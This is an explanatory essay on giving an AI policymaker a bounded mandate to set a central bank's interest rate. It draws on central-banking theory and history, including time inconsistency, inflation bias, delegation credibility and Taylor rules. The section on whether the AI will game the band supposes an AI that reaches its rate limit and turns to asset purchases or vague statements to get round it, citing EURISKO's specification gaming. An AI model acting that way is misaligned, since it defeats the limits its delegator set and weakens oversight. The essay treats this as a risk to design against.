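# Bounded mandates for AI policymakers: lessons from central banking

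## What is a bounded mandate, and who would give one to an AI?

A bounded mandate gives a decision-maker control of a policy instrument, such as an interest rate or a tax rate, within limits that someone else has set in advance. Central banks, the public institutions that manage a country's money, have held mandates of roughly this kind for decades, and economists have studied them longer than any other holder of such a mandate. In 2026 a few writers proposed giving the central banker's job to an AI. No government has adopted the proposal, but it raises the practical question of what limits to set for such a machine.

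Suppose a legislature lets an AI set its central bank's interest rate on the following terms. The AI should keep inflation, the yearly rise in the general level of prices, near 2%. It may choose any rate between 2% and 5%. It may change the rate only at eight scheduled meetings a year, by no more than a quarter of a percentage point each time. The legislature can suspend these terms in a war or a banking panic.

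The interest rate here is the *policy lever*, the quantity the policymaker sets directly, and inflation is the *target*, the outcome the policymaker uses the lever to influence. The range from 2% to 5% is a *lever band*. If the legislature had also required inflation to stay between 1% and 3%, that range would be a *target band*. The quarter-point cap is a *step limit*, and the provision for wars and panics is an *escape clause*. The legislature is the *delegator* because it grants the mandate and can change it. In other cases, the delegator might be a ministry, a company's board or a popular vote. The AI system that holds the mandate is the *AI policymaker*, and everyone who responds to its decisions, from homebuyers to trading algorithms, is *the public*.

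Central bankers normally change rates by a quarter of a percentage point at a time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Banks in a Bind*, a podcast episode of October 2026, Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counted a US rate 75 basis points (0.75 percentage points) higher by April as three more hikes. With eight meetings a year, the imaginary mandate's quarter-point limit lets the rate move at most 2 points in a year. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) in May 2026, has raised the possibility of holding six meetings instead of eight, according to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed*. That would cut the yearly maximum to 1.5 points, even with the step limit unchanged. People write escape clauses for months like March 2020, when the pandemic arrived and the Fed cut its rate by 1.5 points in under two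 weeks, at unscheduled meetings. An AI under this mandate would have needed six meetings, most of a year, to do the same.

### Why software can enforce one band and not the other

A few lines of code can enforce both the lever band and the step limit. If the current rate is *r*, the lowest permitted next rate is the larger of 2% and *r* − 0.25, and the highest is the smaller of 5% and *r* + 0.25. With the rate at 3.5%, the AI may pick anything from 3.25% to 3.75%. If it asks for 4.5%, the program either sends out 3.75% or rejects the request and leaves the rate unchanged. The limits hold whatever the AI's skill or motives, provided that it cannot rewrite the program and that the central bank's trading desk takes orders only from the program.

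Nobody can write that program for inflation, which is an average over millions of prices that other people set. Interest rates move it slowly, and many other things move it too, including wars that no interest rate can prevent. *Warsh signals steady Fed outlook despite inflation jump* (Brown, 2026) reported that the Fed raised rates in September 2026, for the first time since 2023, to contain inflation that the Iran war had fuelled.

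Even a policymaker that makes no mistakes will sometimes miss its inflation target. Suppose that every year it picks the interest rate that makes 2% inflation the central outcome, and that chance then pushes inflation up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Inflation will land outside the 1% to 3% band in about 32% of years. The delegator can therefore punish a miss but cannot rule one out, and it cannot tell from a single miss whether the policymaker chose badly or was unlucky. A breach of the lever band, by contrast, is visible immediately and cannot be excused as bad luck.

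The drawback is that hardly anyone cares about the lever for its own sake. An AI could keep the interest rate between 2% and 5% for ten years, obey every term the code checks, and still leave the country with 8% inflation.

### How an interest rate reaches prices

A central bank controls a very short-term interest rate, roughly what banks charge each other for overnight loans. Banks pass changes in that rate on to their customers. When loans become more expensive, people buy fewer houses and firms buy fewer machines, and sellers facing weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. In *In Our Time*, a speech at the annual Jackson Hole symposium, Warsh (2026) called short-term rates the Fed's predominant tool and described the Fed's job as keeping total demand broadly in line with total supply. He added that the Fed observes only activity and has to infer supply.

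The effect of an interest rate also depends heavily on how much inflation people expect. If a loan charges 4% and everybody expects 2% inflation, the real cost of the loan is about 2%, because the borrower expects to repay in money that has lost 2% of its value. If the public comes to expect 4% inflation, the real cost falls to about zero. Borrowing becomes more attractive, and firms that expect their rivals to charge 4% more next year raise their own prices in advance. Policy has become looser even though the policymaker has not moved the lever. To bring the real cost back to 2%, the policymaker must raise the rate to 6%, which the imaginary mandate forbids. A lever band that looked generous can therefore become too narrow when expectations change.

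What they believe depends on *credibility*, which is how much the public expects the policymaker to do what it has announced. Financial markets act on such beliefs within minutes. On July 29, 2026, the Fed left its rate unchanged, and Warsh was vague at the press conference about the chance of an increase. Stocks and bonds sold off, and some analysts saw a lack of commitment to beating inflation. Axios also attributed part of the fall to traders unwinding bets on a hike, and prices recovered in the following days. In October, between meetings, traders' odds of a rate rise that month jumped from 22% to 50% after a report showed higher inflation than expected, then fell to 28% by the next afternoon, Brown reported.

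### Freedom over the goal, freedom over the lever

Economists distinguish between a central bank's goal independence, which is the freedom to choose its aims, and its instrument independence, which is the freedom to choose how to use its policy tools to meet them. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target at 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate. A bounded mandate grants some instrument independence but no goal independence.

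The American mandate is less clear. Congress has given the Fed three goals: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Orphanides (2024), in a history of how the Fed has interpreted these goals, calls the mandate "muddled" and argues that the three cannot all be achieved at once. The Fed therefore has to interpret the law before acting on it, and Orphanides finds that its success has varied with the interpretation. The Fed also chose the 2% inflation target, which is not in the law. Warsh treats it as a "firm, fixed target" and, unlike Orphanides, sees no conflict between low inflation and high employment over the medium term.

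This disagreement matters more if an AI sets policy. An AI given the American statute as it stands would have to decide for itself how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lowering inflation by one percentage point. The delegator would have given it discretion over the goal without meaning to. To delegate control over only the policy instrument, the delegator has to specify the numerical target, the price index, and what to do when the goals conflict.

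### From Friedman's computer to Mallaby's Milton

People wanted to automate the Fed before any machine could plausibly have run it. Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist who won the Nobel prize in 1976, liked to say that he would replace the Fed with a computer. The computer's task would have been simple, because Friedman wanted the stock of money to grow by the same percentage every year, whatever the news. His reasoning rests on the identity money × velocity = prices × output, where velocity is the number of times a year the average dollar changes hands. If velocity holds steady and output grows by 3% a year, then money growth of 5% yields inflation of about 2%.

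This is a *rule*, which fixes in advance how the lever responds to events. Under Friedman's rule, it does not respond at all. *Discretion* instead lets the policymaker choose afresh each time. Friedman distrusted officials' judgement. Later economists found a reason to constrain even good officials, *time inconsistency*, which means that the best plan announced today stops being the best choice once people have acted on it. A machine that follows Friedman's rule needs no lever band because it has nothing to decide. The rule's weakness is that velocity does not hold steady. Warsh still thinks that "money matters" but concedes that financial innovation alters the links between money and the economy.

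In 2020, Jon Danielsson, a financial economist in London, and his colleagues imagined a much more capable machine. They called it BoB, the Bank of England Bot, in *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a column on VoxEU, a site for policy economists. BoB has objectives and decides how to meet them. They expected it to climb the ranks as a junior employee might. In their scenario, it does cheap, useful work, its superiors come to rely on it, and trust "creeps up" on them until switching it off would endanger critical systems.

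They foresaw benefits from using BoB in monetary policy, where it would collect data and produce forecasts for a human committee. They were alarmed about using it to manage financial crises and the stability of the whole system, because the events that matter most there are unprecedented and so missing from the training data. People would have to fix BoB's objectives in advance, they argued, and a machine with fixed objectives in a very complex environment will sooner or later do something no human would. Their worry that nobody could easily ask BoB for an explanation has dated, since the language models of 2026 will explain a rate decision at any length, though a fluent explanation doesn't prove what produced the decision. The worry about fixed objectives has held up better, and it supports limiting the AI's control over the rate, because a band at least caps how far the AI can move the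 rate in pursuit of a wrong objective. By 2023, in VoxEU's *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, the discussion had moved on to which tasks a central bank can safely hand over and which must stay with people.

The blogger Charles Fitzgerald has been nominating software for the Fed since 2009, mostly as a joke. Platformonomics' *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era* (2026) is a mock press release in which President Trump picks an AI named Monet47 as chairman, to pursue price stability and maximum employment without human irrationality.

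The idea appeared in the *New York Times* on November 26, 2026, in "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots", an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a biographer of the former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan. Mallaby argues that advances in AI mean "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come", and he names the system Milton. Fitzgerald (2026) replied with delight within days in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*, adopting the name and noting the essay's kind words for Friedman and his theory of money. Friedman's computer was attractive because it would exercise no judgement, whereas Mallaby's case starts from how capable AI has become. A capable system with discretion is the sort of policymaker for which a delegator would want a band.

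### What central banks use AI for now

No central bank has announced that an AI sets its policy rate, within a band or otherwise. Central banks use AI for work that supports the decision, such as gathering data, analysing it and forecasting. Axios reports that dozens of Fed employees are trying out generative AI in a closed test environment to see whether it yields better data and analysis. Outside researchers have simulated the decision itself. According to a podcast from the asset manager Aberdeen Investments, a team under a Professor Sinclair built AI versions of the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee from their speeches, biographies and regional data, and had them debate and vote. More political pressure produced more dissenting votes in the simulation.

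Warsh is the most prominent enthusiast, but he wants AI to inform the Fed's decisions, whereas Mallaby's idea is to have AI make them. Before taking office, Warsh built two bots, "Milton" and "Tobin", fed them the collected works of the economists Milton Friedman and James Tobin, and asked them about current economic questions. (Mallaby's AI is also called Milton, by coincidence.) Warsh hopes that live information from retailers, banks and other companies will eventually tell the Fed more than government surveys, which arrive late and then get revised. In October he predicted that AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy", a line reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026). He meant that AI would improve forecasts. "We torture data with old-fashioned models", he said, and he predicted that this would soon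 stop.

Warsh has been much more guarded about decisions. At Jackson Hole he declined to commit to an explicit formula for the interest rate. He named the Taylor rule, which computes a rate from inflation and the state of the economy, and said that knowledge "just doesn't extend that far—at least not yet". An AI policymaker whose program anyone could inspect would amount to a very long formula of this kind. His "not yet" allows for a formula later, and he promised to work on "more robust rules to guide policy decisions", but he stopped short of saying that rules should make the decisions. In November *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) quoted him as saying "Humans must be the deciders".

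Much of what Fed chairman Warsh says about AI concerns its effects on the economy rather than the running of the Fed. His remarks at a Fed conference in San Francisco on November 16 were mostly about how AI may bring faster growth, widespread job losses, or a steep fall in share prices if the huge investments in it disappoint, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026). Proposals to give an AI a mandate have so far come from an essayist and a blogger, neither of whom has the authority to grant one.

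### Will the AI game the band, and will the band hold?

If a delegator did make the offer, two things could go wrong even if the code worked perfectly. The first is that the AI might game the band. Danielsson and his colleagues recall EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat its human rivals in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of its fleet faster. No rule forbade this, because human admirals had never needed one. This is an example of *specification gaming*, which means meeting a stated objective or limit in a way that defeats its author's purpose. A band on the interest rate would not limit the Fed's other tools. The Fed also owns $6.7 trillion of assets, which it can add to or sell, and its chairman can move markets with a vague answer. An AI that had reached the edge of its band might turn to one of these tools instead. The second problem is who could stop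 the AI and who would answer for the damage.

The other danger is that people adapt to the band and it stops working. VoxEU's column on BoB argues that the machine has to watch the entire financial system while an opponent needs only one loophole, and that traders who deal with it often enough can work out its objectives from its behaviour. Random responses would make those objectives harder to infer, but regulators owe the firms they supervise transparent and equal treatment. The column suggests the problem might be milder in monetary policy, where people already tolerate some deliberate vagueness. *Goodhart's law* likewise holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. According to the *Lucas critique*, this can happen because people change how they make decisions when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy can change too.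 A delegator can test a proposed band against decades of past data, but those data come from a public that had never dealt with the AI.

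## Why bind a policymaker who is competent and well-meaning?

Friedman argued for a rule because officials know little about when, and how strongly, money affects the economy. A good enough AI forecaster might remove that reason, but better forecasting does not solve time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) wrote in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Their imaginary policymaker pursues a goal that the whole society shares and knows exactly what each action will do and when. If that policymaker picks the best action afresh at each date, society still ends up worse off than it would under a good rule.

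Kydland and Prescott's plainest illustration is a flood plain. Suppose a country would be better off if nobody built houses there. Nobody would build if everyone knew that the government would never put up dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, so a government that cares about its citizens will do it. People expect this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. A kinder or cleverer government would do no better, but a law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

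Patents pose the same problem. Once a drug exists, the best policy is to let anyone copy it, but if a government always did so, companies would soon develop few new drugs. Hardly anyone proposes deciding on patent protection after each invention, yet economists at the time were recommending that procedure for inflation and unemployment.

An engineer steering a rocket can recalculate the best course every second because the rocket's path doesn't depend on guesses about the engineer's next move. House builders, inventors and wage negotiators do guess what a policymaker will do, and they act on their guesses before the policymaker moves. A policymaker who keeps recalculating the best policy can therefore get worse results than one bound by a rule. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this problem doesn't require a conflict of interest and arises even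 in a society of identical households.

### The arithmetic of a broken promise

For inflation, economists still start from the model that Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, helped to make standard. In a textbook version, firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour turns out to be cheap, firms hire more people, and output rises:

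y = π − πᵉ

Here π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation the public expected when it agreed on wages, and y is output, measured as a percentage above or below the level the economy can sustain. Only surprises move output. The policymaker tries to make the following cost as small as possible:

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

L is the loss to society, λ (lambda) is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation, and k is how far above the sustainable level society would like output to be. k can be positive even for a benevolent policymaker who faces no election, because taxes on work and firms with the power to overcharge both hold output below what would be best for everyone. The example here uses λ = 0.5 and k = 2. The best inflation rate in this formula is zero, but one can read π as the distance from any preferred rate, such as 2%. The model also assumes the policymaker chooses inflation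 directly, which leaves out the difficulties of controlling it through an interest rate.

Suppose the policymaker promises zero inflation and the public believes it. If the policymaker keeps the promise, the loss to society is 0² + 0.5 × (0 − 2)² = 2. But with wages already fixed, inflation of 1% would raise output by 1% and reduce the loss to 1² + 0.5 × (1 − 2)² = 1.5. (The loss is smallest, at 1.33, when surprise inflation is about 0.67%.) A policymaker who cares only about society's welfare will therefore break the promise.

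The public can do the same calculation. With these numbers, the policymaker's best choice is π = (2 + πᵉ)/3. If people expect zero inflation, they will get 0.67%, and if they expect 0.67%, they will get 0.89%. Inflation matches expectations only when people expect 1%. At that point nobody is surprised, so output is back at its sustainable level and society has inflation without any extra output. The loss is 1² + 0.5 × (0 − 2)² = 3. In general, inflation settles at λ × k, and economists call this excess the inflation bias.

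Greater skill doesn't help here. An AI that chose the best policy afresh at every date would end up with a loss of 3, while a less skilled official who kept promises out of habit would end up with a loss of 2. Kydland and Prescott point out that choosing afresh each time fails even when the public can only partly predict the policymaker's decisions.

Now suppose the law forbids inflation above 0.4%. If the public expects 0.4%, the policymaker would prefer 0.8% but can deliver only 0.4%. The public's expectation is therefore correct, and the loss is 0.4² + 2 = 2.16. Discretion raised the loss by 1 compared with a kept promise, and the cap removes 84% of that increase without requiring anyone to trust the policymaker's word. A cap of 1% or higher would have no effect, because inflation would settle at 1% anyway.

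In practice, the cap would have to apply to the policymaker's lever, the interest rate. The temptation is to set rates too low, so in the legislature's hypothetical mandate the 2% floor would serve roughly the same purpose as the cap. The 5% ceiling would not help with this temptation and would need another justification, such as protecting borrowers from an AI with a badly written objective.

### Remedies short of a hard limit

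Reputation is the simplest substitute for a law, because a policymaker who will face the same public next year has something to lose by cheating. Suppose that after any broken promise the public expects 1% inflation for the whole of the following year. Cheating on a promise of zero inflation then gains 0.67 this year (2 minus 1.33) and loses 1 next year (3 minus 2). A policymaker who weights next year at least two thirds as heavily as this year will keep the promise. If the weight is only 40%, the lowest inflation rate people will believe is 0.25%. In Barro and Gordon's own example, inflation is also between the rates under the ideal rule and pure discretion, and it is closer to the discretionary rate the more heavily the policymaker discounts the future.

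This remedy depends on the policymaker still being there next year and caring about it, which is not obviously true of a government facing an election soon or an AI model that its owner plans to retire. It also doesn't immediately help a newcomer, since a reputation takes time to acquire. According to *Panel Discussion I* (2005), published in the St. Louis Fed's review, the early papers largely left open how a central bank gains credibility in the first place, and Kenneth Rogoff took up the question there.

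In 1985, Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the central banker's λ is 0.2 instead of society's 0.5, inflation settles at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4%, and society's loss is 2.16, the same as under the cap.

The two arrangements differ when the economy suffers a shock. Suppose that, after people have agreed on wages, a rare oil shortage threatens to cut output by 3%. A policymaker with society's own λ would let inflation rise by an extra point and limit the fall in output to 2%. Rogoff's conservative banker allows only half a point, and output falls by 2.5%. The policymaker under the 0.4% cap has no room to let inflation rise, so output falls by the full 3%. How much room a band should leave for such events requires a separate calculation, which starts from this trade-off. The economists Debelle and Fischer thought Germany's Bundesbank, the usual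 model of a tough central bank, had given up a lot of output to keep prices stable in 1993–94. They found it puzzling that a bank with such "massive credibility" had needed two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low, and concluded that more independence is not necessarily better than less.

Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 to keep the banker's flexibility but change the banker's incentives with a contract. In the example, the first small amount of surprise inflation is worth 2 to the policymaker per percentage point, so the contract charges the policymaker 2 for every point of inflation. This removes the temptation, so average inflation is zero and the loss in ordinary times is 2. When the oil shortage comes, the banker still raises inflation by the full extra point that society would want. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson,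 1995) achieves much of this with a more familiar tool, an inflation target set below the rate society wants. In the example, a delegator who wanted 2% would tell the bank to aim for 1%. Svensson found that such targets can remove the bias, though in a richer model they leave inflation too variable, and thought them much easier to introduce than contracts.

Walsh's contract and Rogoff's remedy look easier to apply to an AI than to a human governor. It is hard to decide what a human governor's fine should be, and a rich governor might not care about it. For an AI trained by reward, the fine is one more term in the reward, and Rogoff's λ is a number that somebody sets. But *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* explains that the simple proportional penalty is right only when the central bank shares society's preferences. Otherwise, the best contract is more complicated.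 A delegator who isn't sure what preferences its AI learned in training therefore can't work out the right fine.

### Do central bankers feel the temptation at all?

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, objects that central bankers do not try to push output above its sustainable level, which means k = 0 in the model. Keeping a promise of zero inflation then produces no loss, surprise inflation brings no gain, and the inflation bias disappears. Blinder (2006) likewise measured output from its natural level when he wrote down a central bank's loss in *Monetary Policy Today*. He declared the debate about inflation bias over, "although others may disagree".

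Bennett McCallum had reached a similar view for different reasons. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that an unconstrained central bank need not behave as the model predicts. A bank that understands the trap can avoid it by keeping average inflation low, and it can still fight recessions because how it responds to them is a separate choice.

This is a good objection to the simple model, and the low inflation that many countries had when Blinder wrote supports it. But it depends on the objective having exactly the right shape. Blinder himself asks why the objective should penalize low unemployment at all, and then reports an answer from another economist, Alex Cukierman, that the inflation bias comes back if the loss counts only high unemployment. Set k = 0 and suppose chance will push output up or down by 1% after the policymaker has acted. If only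 shortfalls count, the policymaker will accept a little extra inflation to reduce the possible shortfall. The public comes to expect this, and inflation settles at 0.25% with output no higher on average. An AI told to pursue "maximum employment", in the words of the American statute, could easily end up with a lopsided objective like this.

There is also a commitment problem that survives even when k is zero and the loss is symmetric. Firms that set prices today must live with them for a while, so let this year's inflation depend on what people expect for next year. An oil shock adds 3 points to inflation this year and nothing afterwards:

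π₁ = (expected π₂) + y₁ + 3, and π₂ = y₂

Inflation is again measured from its target, and λ is still 0.5. A policymaker who decides afresh each year will put inflation on target in the second year, because the shock will have gone by then. Firms know this, so the best the policymaker can do in the first year is to accept inflation 1 point above target and output 2% below normal, which gives a loss of 3.

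A policymaker who could commit would promise to keep policy tight for a second year, leaving inflation about half a point under target and output about half a per cent below normal. Firms that believe this raise their prices less today. First-year inflation is then only 0.8 points above target, output falls by 1.6%, and the total loss over the two years drops from 3 to 2.45. By the second year, though, that benefit has already been gained. Keeping the promise would add 0.45 to the loss and bring no further benefit, so a policymaker choosing afresh drops it, even one who never wanted an overheated economy.

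Central banks have little experience making such promises explicitly. Michael Woodford, an American monetary economist, argued in a well-known treatise that they should publicly commit to a rule that depends on history as well as current conditions. Looking back after twenty years, Clerc and Boianovsky (2026) investigate why neither prominent economists nor central banks have endorsed such a commitment.

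### From the AI to whoever can change it

If the policymaker is an AI, the delegator can write k = 0 into its objective, with a symmetric loss, and so build the central banker that Blinder describes instead of searching for a person of the right temperament. If the delegator also freezes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, the AI's preferences won't soften in office and career prospects won't begin to influence it. Surprise inflation brings no gain under this objective, so the AI delivers zero inflation. Society's loss is 2, the same as under a kept promise.

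However, the legislature's own k is still 2. Once the public has agreed on wages, the legislature could reduce society's cost from 2 to 1.33 by having someone retrain the AI, edit its instructions or replace it with a more accommodating model. The public knows this, so if nothing deters the legislature from making such a change, the AI's promise is no more credible than the legislature's, and the cost returns to 3.

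McCallum argued that Walsh's contracts "merely relocate" the problem, because the government has to enforce its contract with the central bank and has a motive not to when the bank inflates. In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Jensen (1997) found that delegation does not overcome the credibility problem at all if the government can reappoint the central banker at any time and at no cost.

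The legislature gains 0.67 by replacing an AI that delivers zero inflation, but replacement can also harm it through lost votes, delay or legal trouble. If that harm exceeds 0.67, the AI stays and zero inflation is credible. If the harm is only 0.24, the legislature will replace an AI that aims at zero but keep one that aims at 0.4%, because it has less to gain from replacing the second.

Jensen finds that reappointment costs improve the poor outcome people get without any reputation, but make the ideal policy harder to sustain. This may be because a patient policymaker keeps its promises to avoid going from a loss of 2 to a loss of 3. Delegation that reduces the loss after a broken promise also weakens that incentive. A partly binding mandate can therefore displace some of the good behaviour that a delegator would otherwise have shown.

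An AI policymaker is, by default, much easier to replace than a central bank governor. Firing a governor makes the front page and often requires a legal reason. Whoever runs an AI can rewrite its instructions in a minute without any outsider knowing, and the new version may keep the same name. Unless the delegator addresses this, an AI central banker starts with less credibility than a human one, however good its objective is.

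Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) answer McCallum by showing how political institutions can slow down the rewriting of a delegation, reduce the gains from rewriting it, or block it entirely. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation, because its mandate is set by a treaty that every member state would have to agree to amend. Kydland and Prescott suggested a cruder device, in which Congress would legislate the policy rules and any new rule would take effect only after two years. By then, most of the wages and prices that a surprise could exploit would have been renegotiated.

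A two-year delay on changes to an AI mandate would have the advantage of covering the objective, the instructions and the choice of model. But it would also force the central bank to run a model that is two years out of date, including any faults found since. An exception for urgent repairs seems unavoidable, and someone would then have to decide whether a new version that happens to favour lower rates counts as a repair. Who should hold that power is a question about overrides. A reasonable compromise would be to delay changes to the objective and the band but allow quicker changes to the model, though this would protect the public only if someone can verify that the new model pursues the old objective.

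### What happens when governments change the policymaker

There is good evidence on how the public reacts when a delegator replaces a policymaker. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They used news coverage to judge which changes were politically motivated, such as Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016, which followed attacks on him. They then compared what happened after political and ordinary changes, allowing for each economy's existing trends.

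After the announcement of a governor's political replacement, short-term interest rates fell, and both expected and actual inflation rose. Economic growth also picked up for a while, which is why loosening policy is tempting. Where the new governor held unorthodox views, long-run inflation expectations rose by 1 percentage point more over two years than in comparable economies, and expectations of long-run growth did not improve. The direction of these effects matches the theory, but their exact sizes deserve some caution because classifying governors involved judgement and political changes were concentrated in a handful of countries.

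It also weakens Blinder's objection. Central bankers may well have k = 0, but the people who appoint them often don't. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) add this to the standard model by assuming that the government picks its central banker to maximise its chance of re-election.

Bolhuis and colleagues also found that in countries where most changes of governor were political, long-term inflation expectations exceeded the official target by about 1 percentage point, and by more than 2 where such changes were the norm. They found no such relationship between expectations and the central bank's legal independence, as scored from its statutes. People seem to judge a mandate by how the delegator has behaved, and the first delegator to an AI will have no record of not interfering with one.

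Political pressure may be easier to detect on an AI policymaker than on a central bank. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* studies a central bank that no outside body can punish, so that only the prospect of bad behaviour by its successors restrains it. Inflation is higher and more volatile than under perfect enforcement. Part of the difficulty is that only the bank can see how much pressure politicians are putting on it, so it can blame pressure that never happened. Politicians press governors in private, as President Nixon did with the Fed chairman Arthur Burns. Pressure on an AI has to arrive as an input, a new instruction or a new round of training, and the delegator could be required to publish all of these. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which would let anyone with access to the running system check that they hadn't changed. These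 measures would make tampering visible and therefore riskier, though still possible.

### Does a new version inherit the old one's promises?

Even an honest delegator will sometimes want to replace its AI. Suppose it does so in the middle of the two-year oil shock. The old model promised to keep policy tight in the second year, and firms held back their prices because they believed it. The new model receives the same objective and accurate data on the economy. It observes that the shock is over and returns inflation to target at once, which is consistent with its objective but breaks the old model's promise.

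Kydland and Prescott thought the central problem was that "there is no mechanism" to make future policymakers weigh how their choices affect what people decide today, even if policymakers are not short-sighted. For software, such a mechanism is at least conceivable. *A Promised Value Approach to Optimal Monetary Policy* (Hills, Nakata and Sunakawa, 2018) shows that the best committed policy can be computed one period at a time if the policymaker carries forward the inflation and output it has promised, treating them as if they were facts about the economy. The handover note to a new model could then be very short. In the oil example, it would give inflation half a point below target and output half a per cent below normal, with an instruction to deliver both.

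The instruction to deliver those numbers is the hard part, because following it causes a loss of 0.45 in the second year and brings no benefit in return. The delegator therefore has the same reason to delete the note as the new model has to ignore it. Human central banks soften this problem by changing slowly. The Fed's governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so a new chairman sits among colleagues who voted for the old promises and have to defend them. An AI upgrade replaces every decision-maker at once. A delegator could run the old and new versions side by side for a year, or publish the promised figures so that a broken promise is at least obvious.

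A lever band applies to a new version of the model from its first day, because the code that checks the interest rate against the floor and ceiling sits outside the model. But the band protects the public only against large reversals. The broken promise in the example was worth half a point of inflation, and a new version could break it while keeping the interest rate well inside a band of 2% to 5%.

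## What happened when central banks were held to rules and targets?

Governments first tried to hold modern central banks to a published number in the 1970s, using targets for money growth. They chose money growth because, by Friedman's identity, a central bank that controls money also controls total spending when velocity is steady, and because anyone can compare the promised growth with the outcome. West Germany announced a target for 1975, Congress asked the Fed for targets the same year, and Britain followed in 1976.

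In 1971 the Bank of England scrapped its ceilings on bank lending and planned to control money growth through interest rates instead, relying on equations that had described the demand for money well in the 1960s. Banks then competed for large deposits and lent out the proceeds. Broad money grew by roughly a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, far faster than the equations implied. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank, drew the lesson now known as Goodhart's law from this episode in a 1975 conference paper, partly as a joke.

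The Bank's next device, nicknamed the corset, penalised any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing short-term bills that their customers sold directly to investors. This let customers borrow without creating deposits, so measured money slowed while much of the borrowing continued. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, the lending returned to the banks' books and broad money jumped by about 5% in a month. Margaret Thatcher's government had just announced a target range of 7–11% for money growth that year. Money grew by nearly 20%, which made policy look far too loose, while interest rates of up to 17% and a deep recession suggested it was tight. Inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983 even though the government had missed its money target. It suspended the target in 1985.

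In the United States, Fed chairman Paul Volcker began controlling money growth in earnest in October 1979 and let interest rates move freely, and they rose to close to 20%. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983. But the Fed's main measure of money, M1 (cash plus checking accounts), was becoming useless as a guide. Its velocity, the amount of spending per dollar of M1, had risen by about 3% a year for decades. In 1982 it fell, partly because banks across the country could now pay interest on checking accounts and people kept savings in them. If money grows by 5% and velocity rises by 3%, spending grows by about 8%. If velocity falls by 3% instead, the same money growth raises spending by only about 2%. The Fed stopped using M1 to guide policy late in 1982 and stopped setting a target for it in 1987. Canada's central bank, under Gerald Bouey, made a similar retreat from M1.

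A range for money growth doesn't fit neatly as either a lever band or a target band, because the central bank could not set money growth directly and nobody wanted a particular rate for its own sake. The Bundesbank kept its money targets until 1998 and missed them in about half of all years, but still had low inflation, so its reputation probably did more to keep inflation low than the targets did.

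### A formula for the lever

In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, proposed a formula for the interest rate itself:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the policy rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the real interest rate that Taylor took as normal. With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the formula gives 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5%. If inflation rises to 5% and the output gap stays the same, the formula gives 9%. The rate rises by 1.5 points for each additional point of inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. Economists call this more than one-for-one response the Taylor principle.

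Taylor's formula closely matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, which most people thought were good. He offered it as a guide and called it "practically impossible" to follow mechanically (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, *Beyond the Taylor Rule*, Jackson Hole symposium, 2025).

A common variant doubles the weight on the output gap, which raises the answer in the first example from 7.5% to 8%. Another adds inertia: each quarter's rate is 85% of the previous quarter's plus 15% of the formula's result. Starting from 3.5%, this version raises the rate to only 4.1% in the first quarter and to about 5.4% after a year. In May 2026 the Atlanta Fed's online calculator produced 4.68%, 4.91% and 6.15% from three versions of the rule, according to GlobeSt's *The Growing Disconnect Between the Fed and Market Signals* (2026), while the actual rate was between 3.50% and 3.75%. All three results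 were above the actual rate, but an AI told only to follow the Taylor rule could have picked rates almost 1.5 percentage points apart.

### Did departures from the rule do harm?

A bill introduced in the US House in 2014 would have required the Fed to name a rule and its chair to testify after any departure from it. Janet Yellen, then the chair, called the idea a "grave mistake", and the bill never became law. In *Policy Rule Legislation in Practice*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan (2016) worked out when the chair would have had to testify. They used only data publicly available at the time and counted a departure whenever the Fed's rate was more than 2 percentage points from the rule's. Under Taylor's original formula, the Fed mostly complied from 1954 to 1974 and never departed from late 1985 to 2000. Its rates were below what the formula prescribed in the later 1970s, above it in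 the early 1980s, and below it again in 2001–06 and 2011–15.

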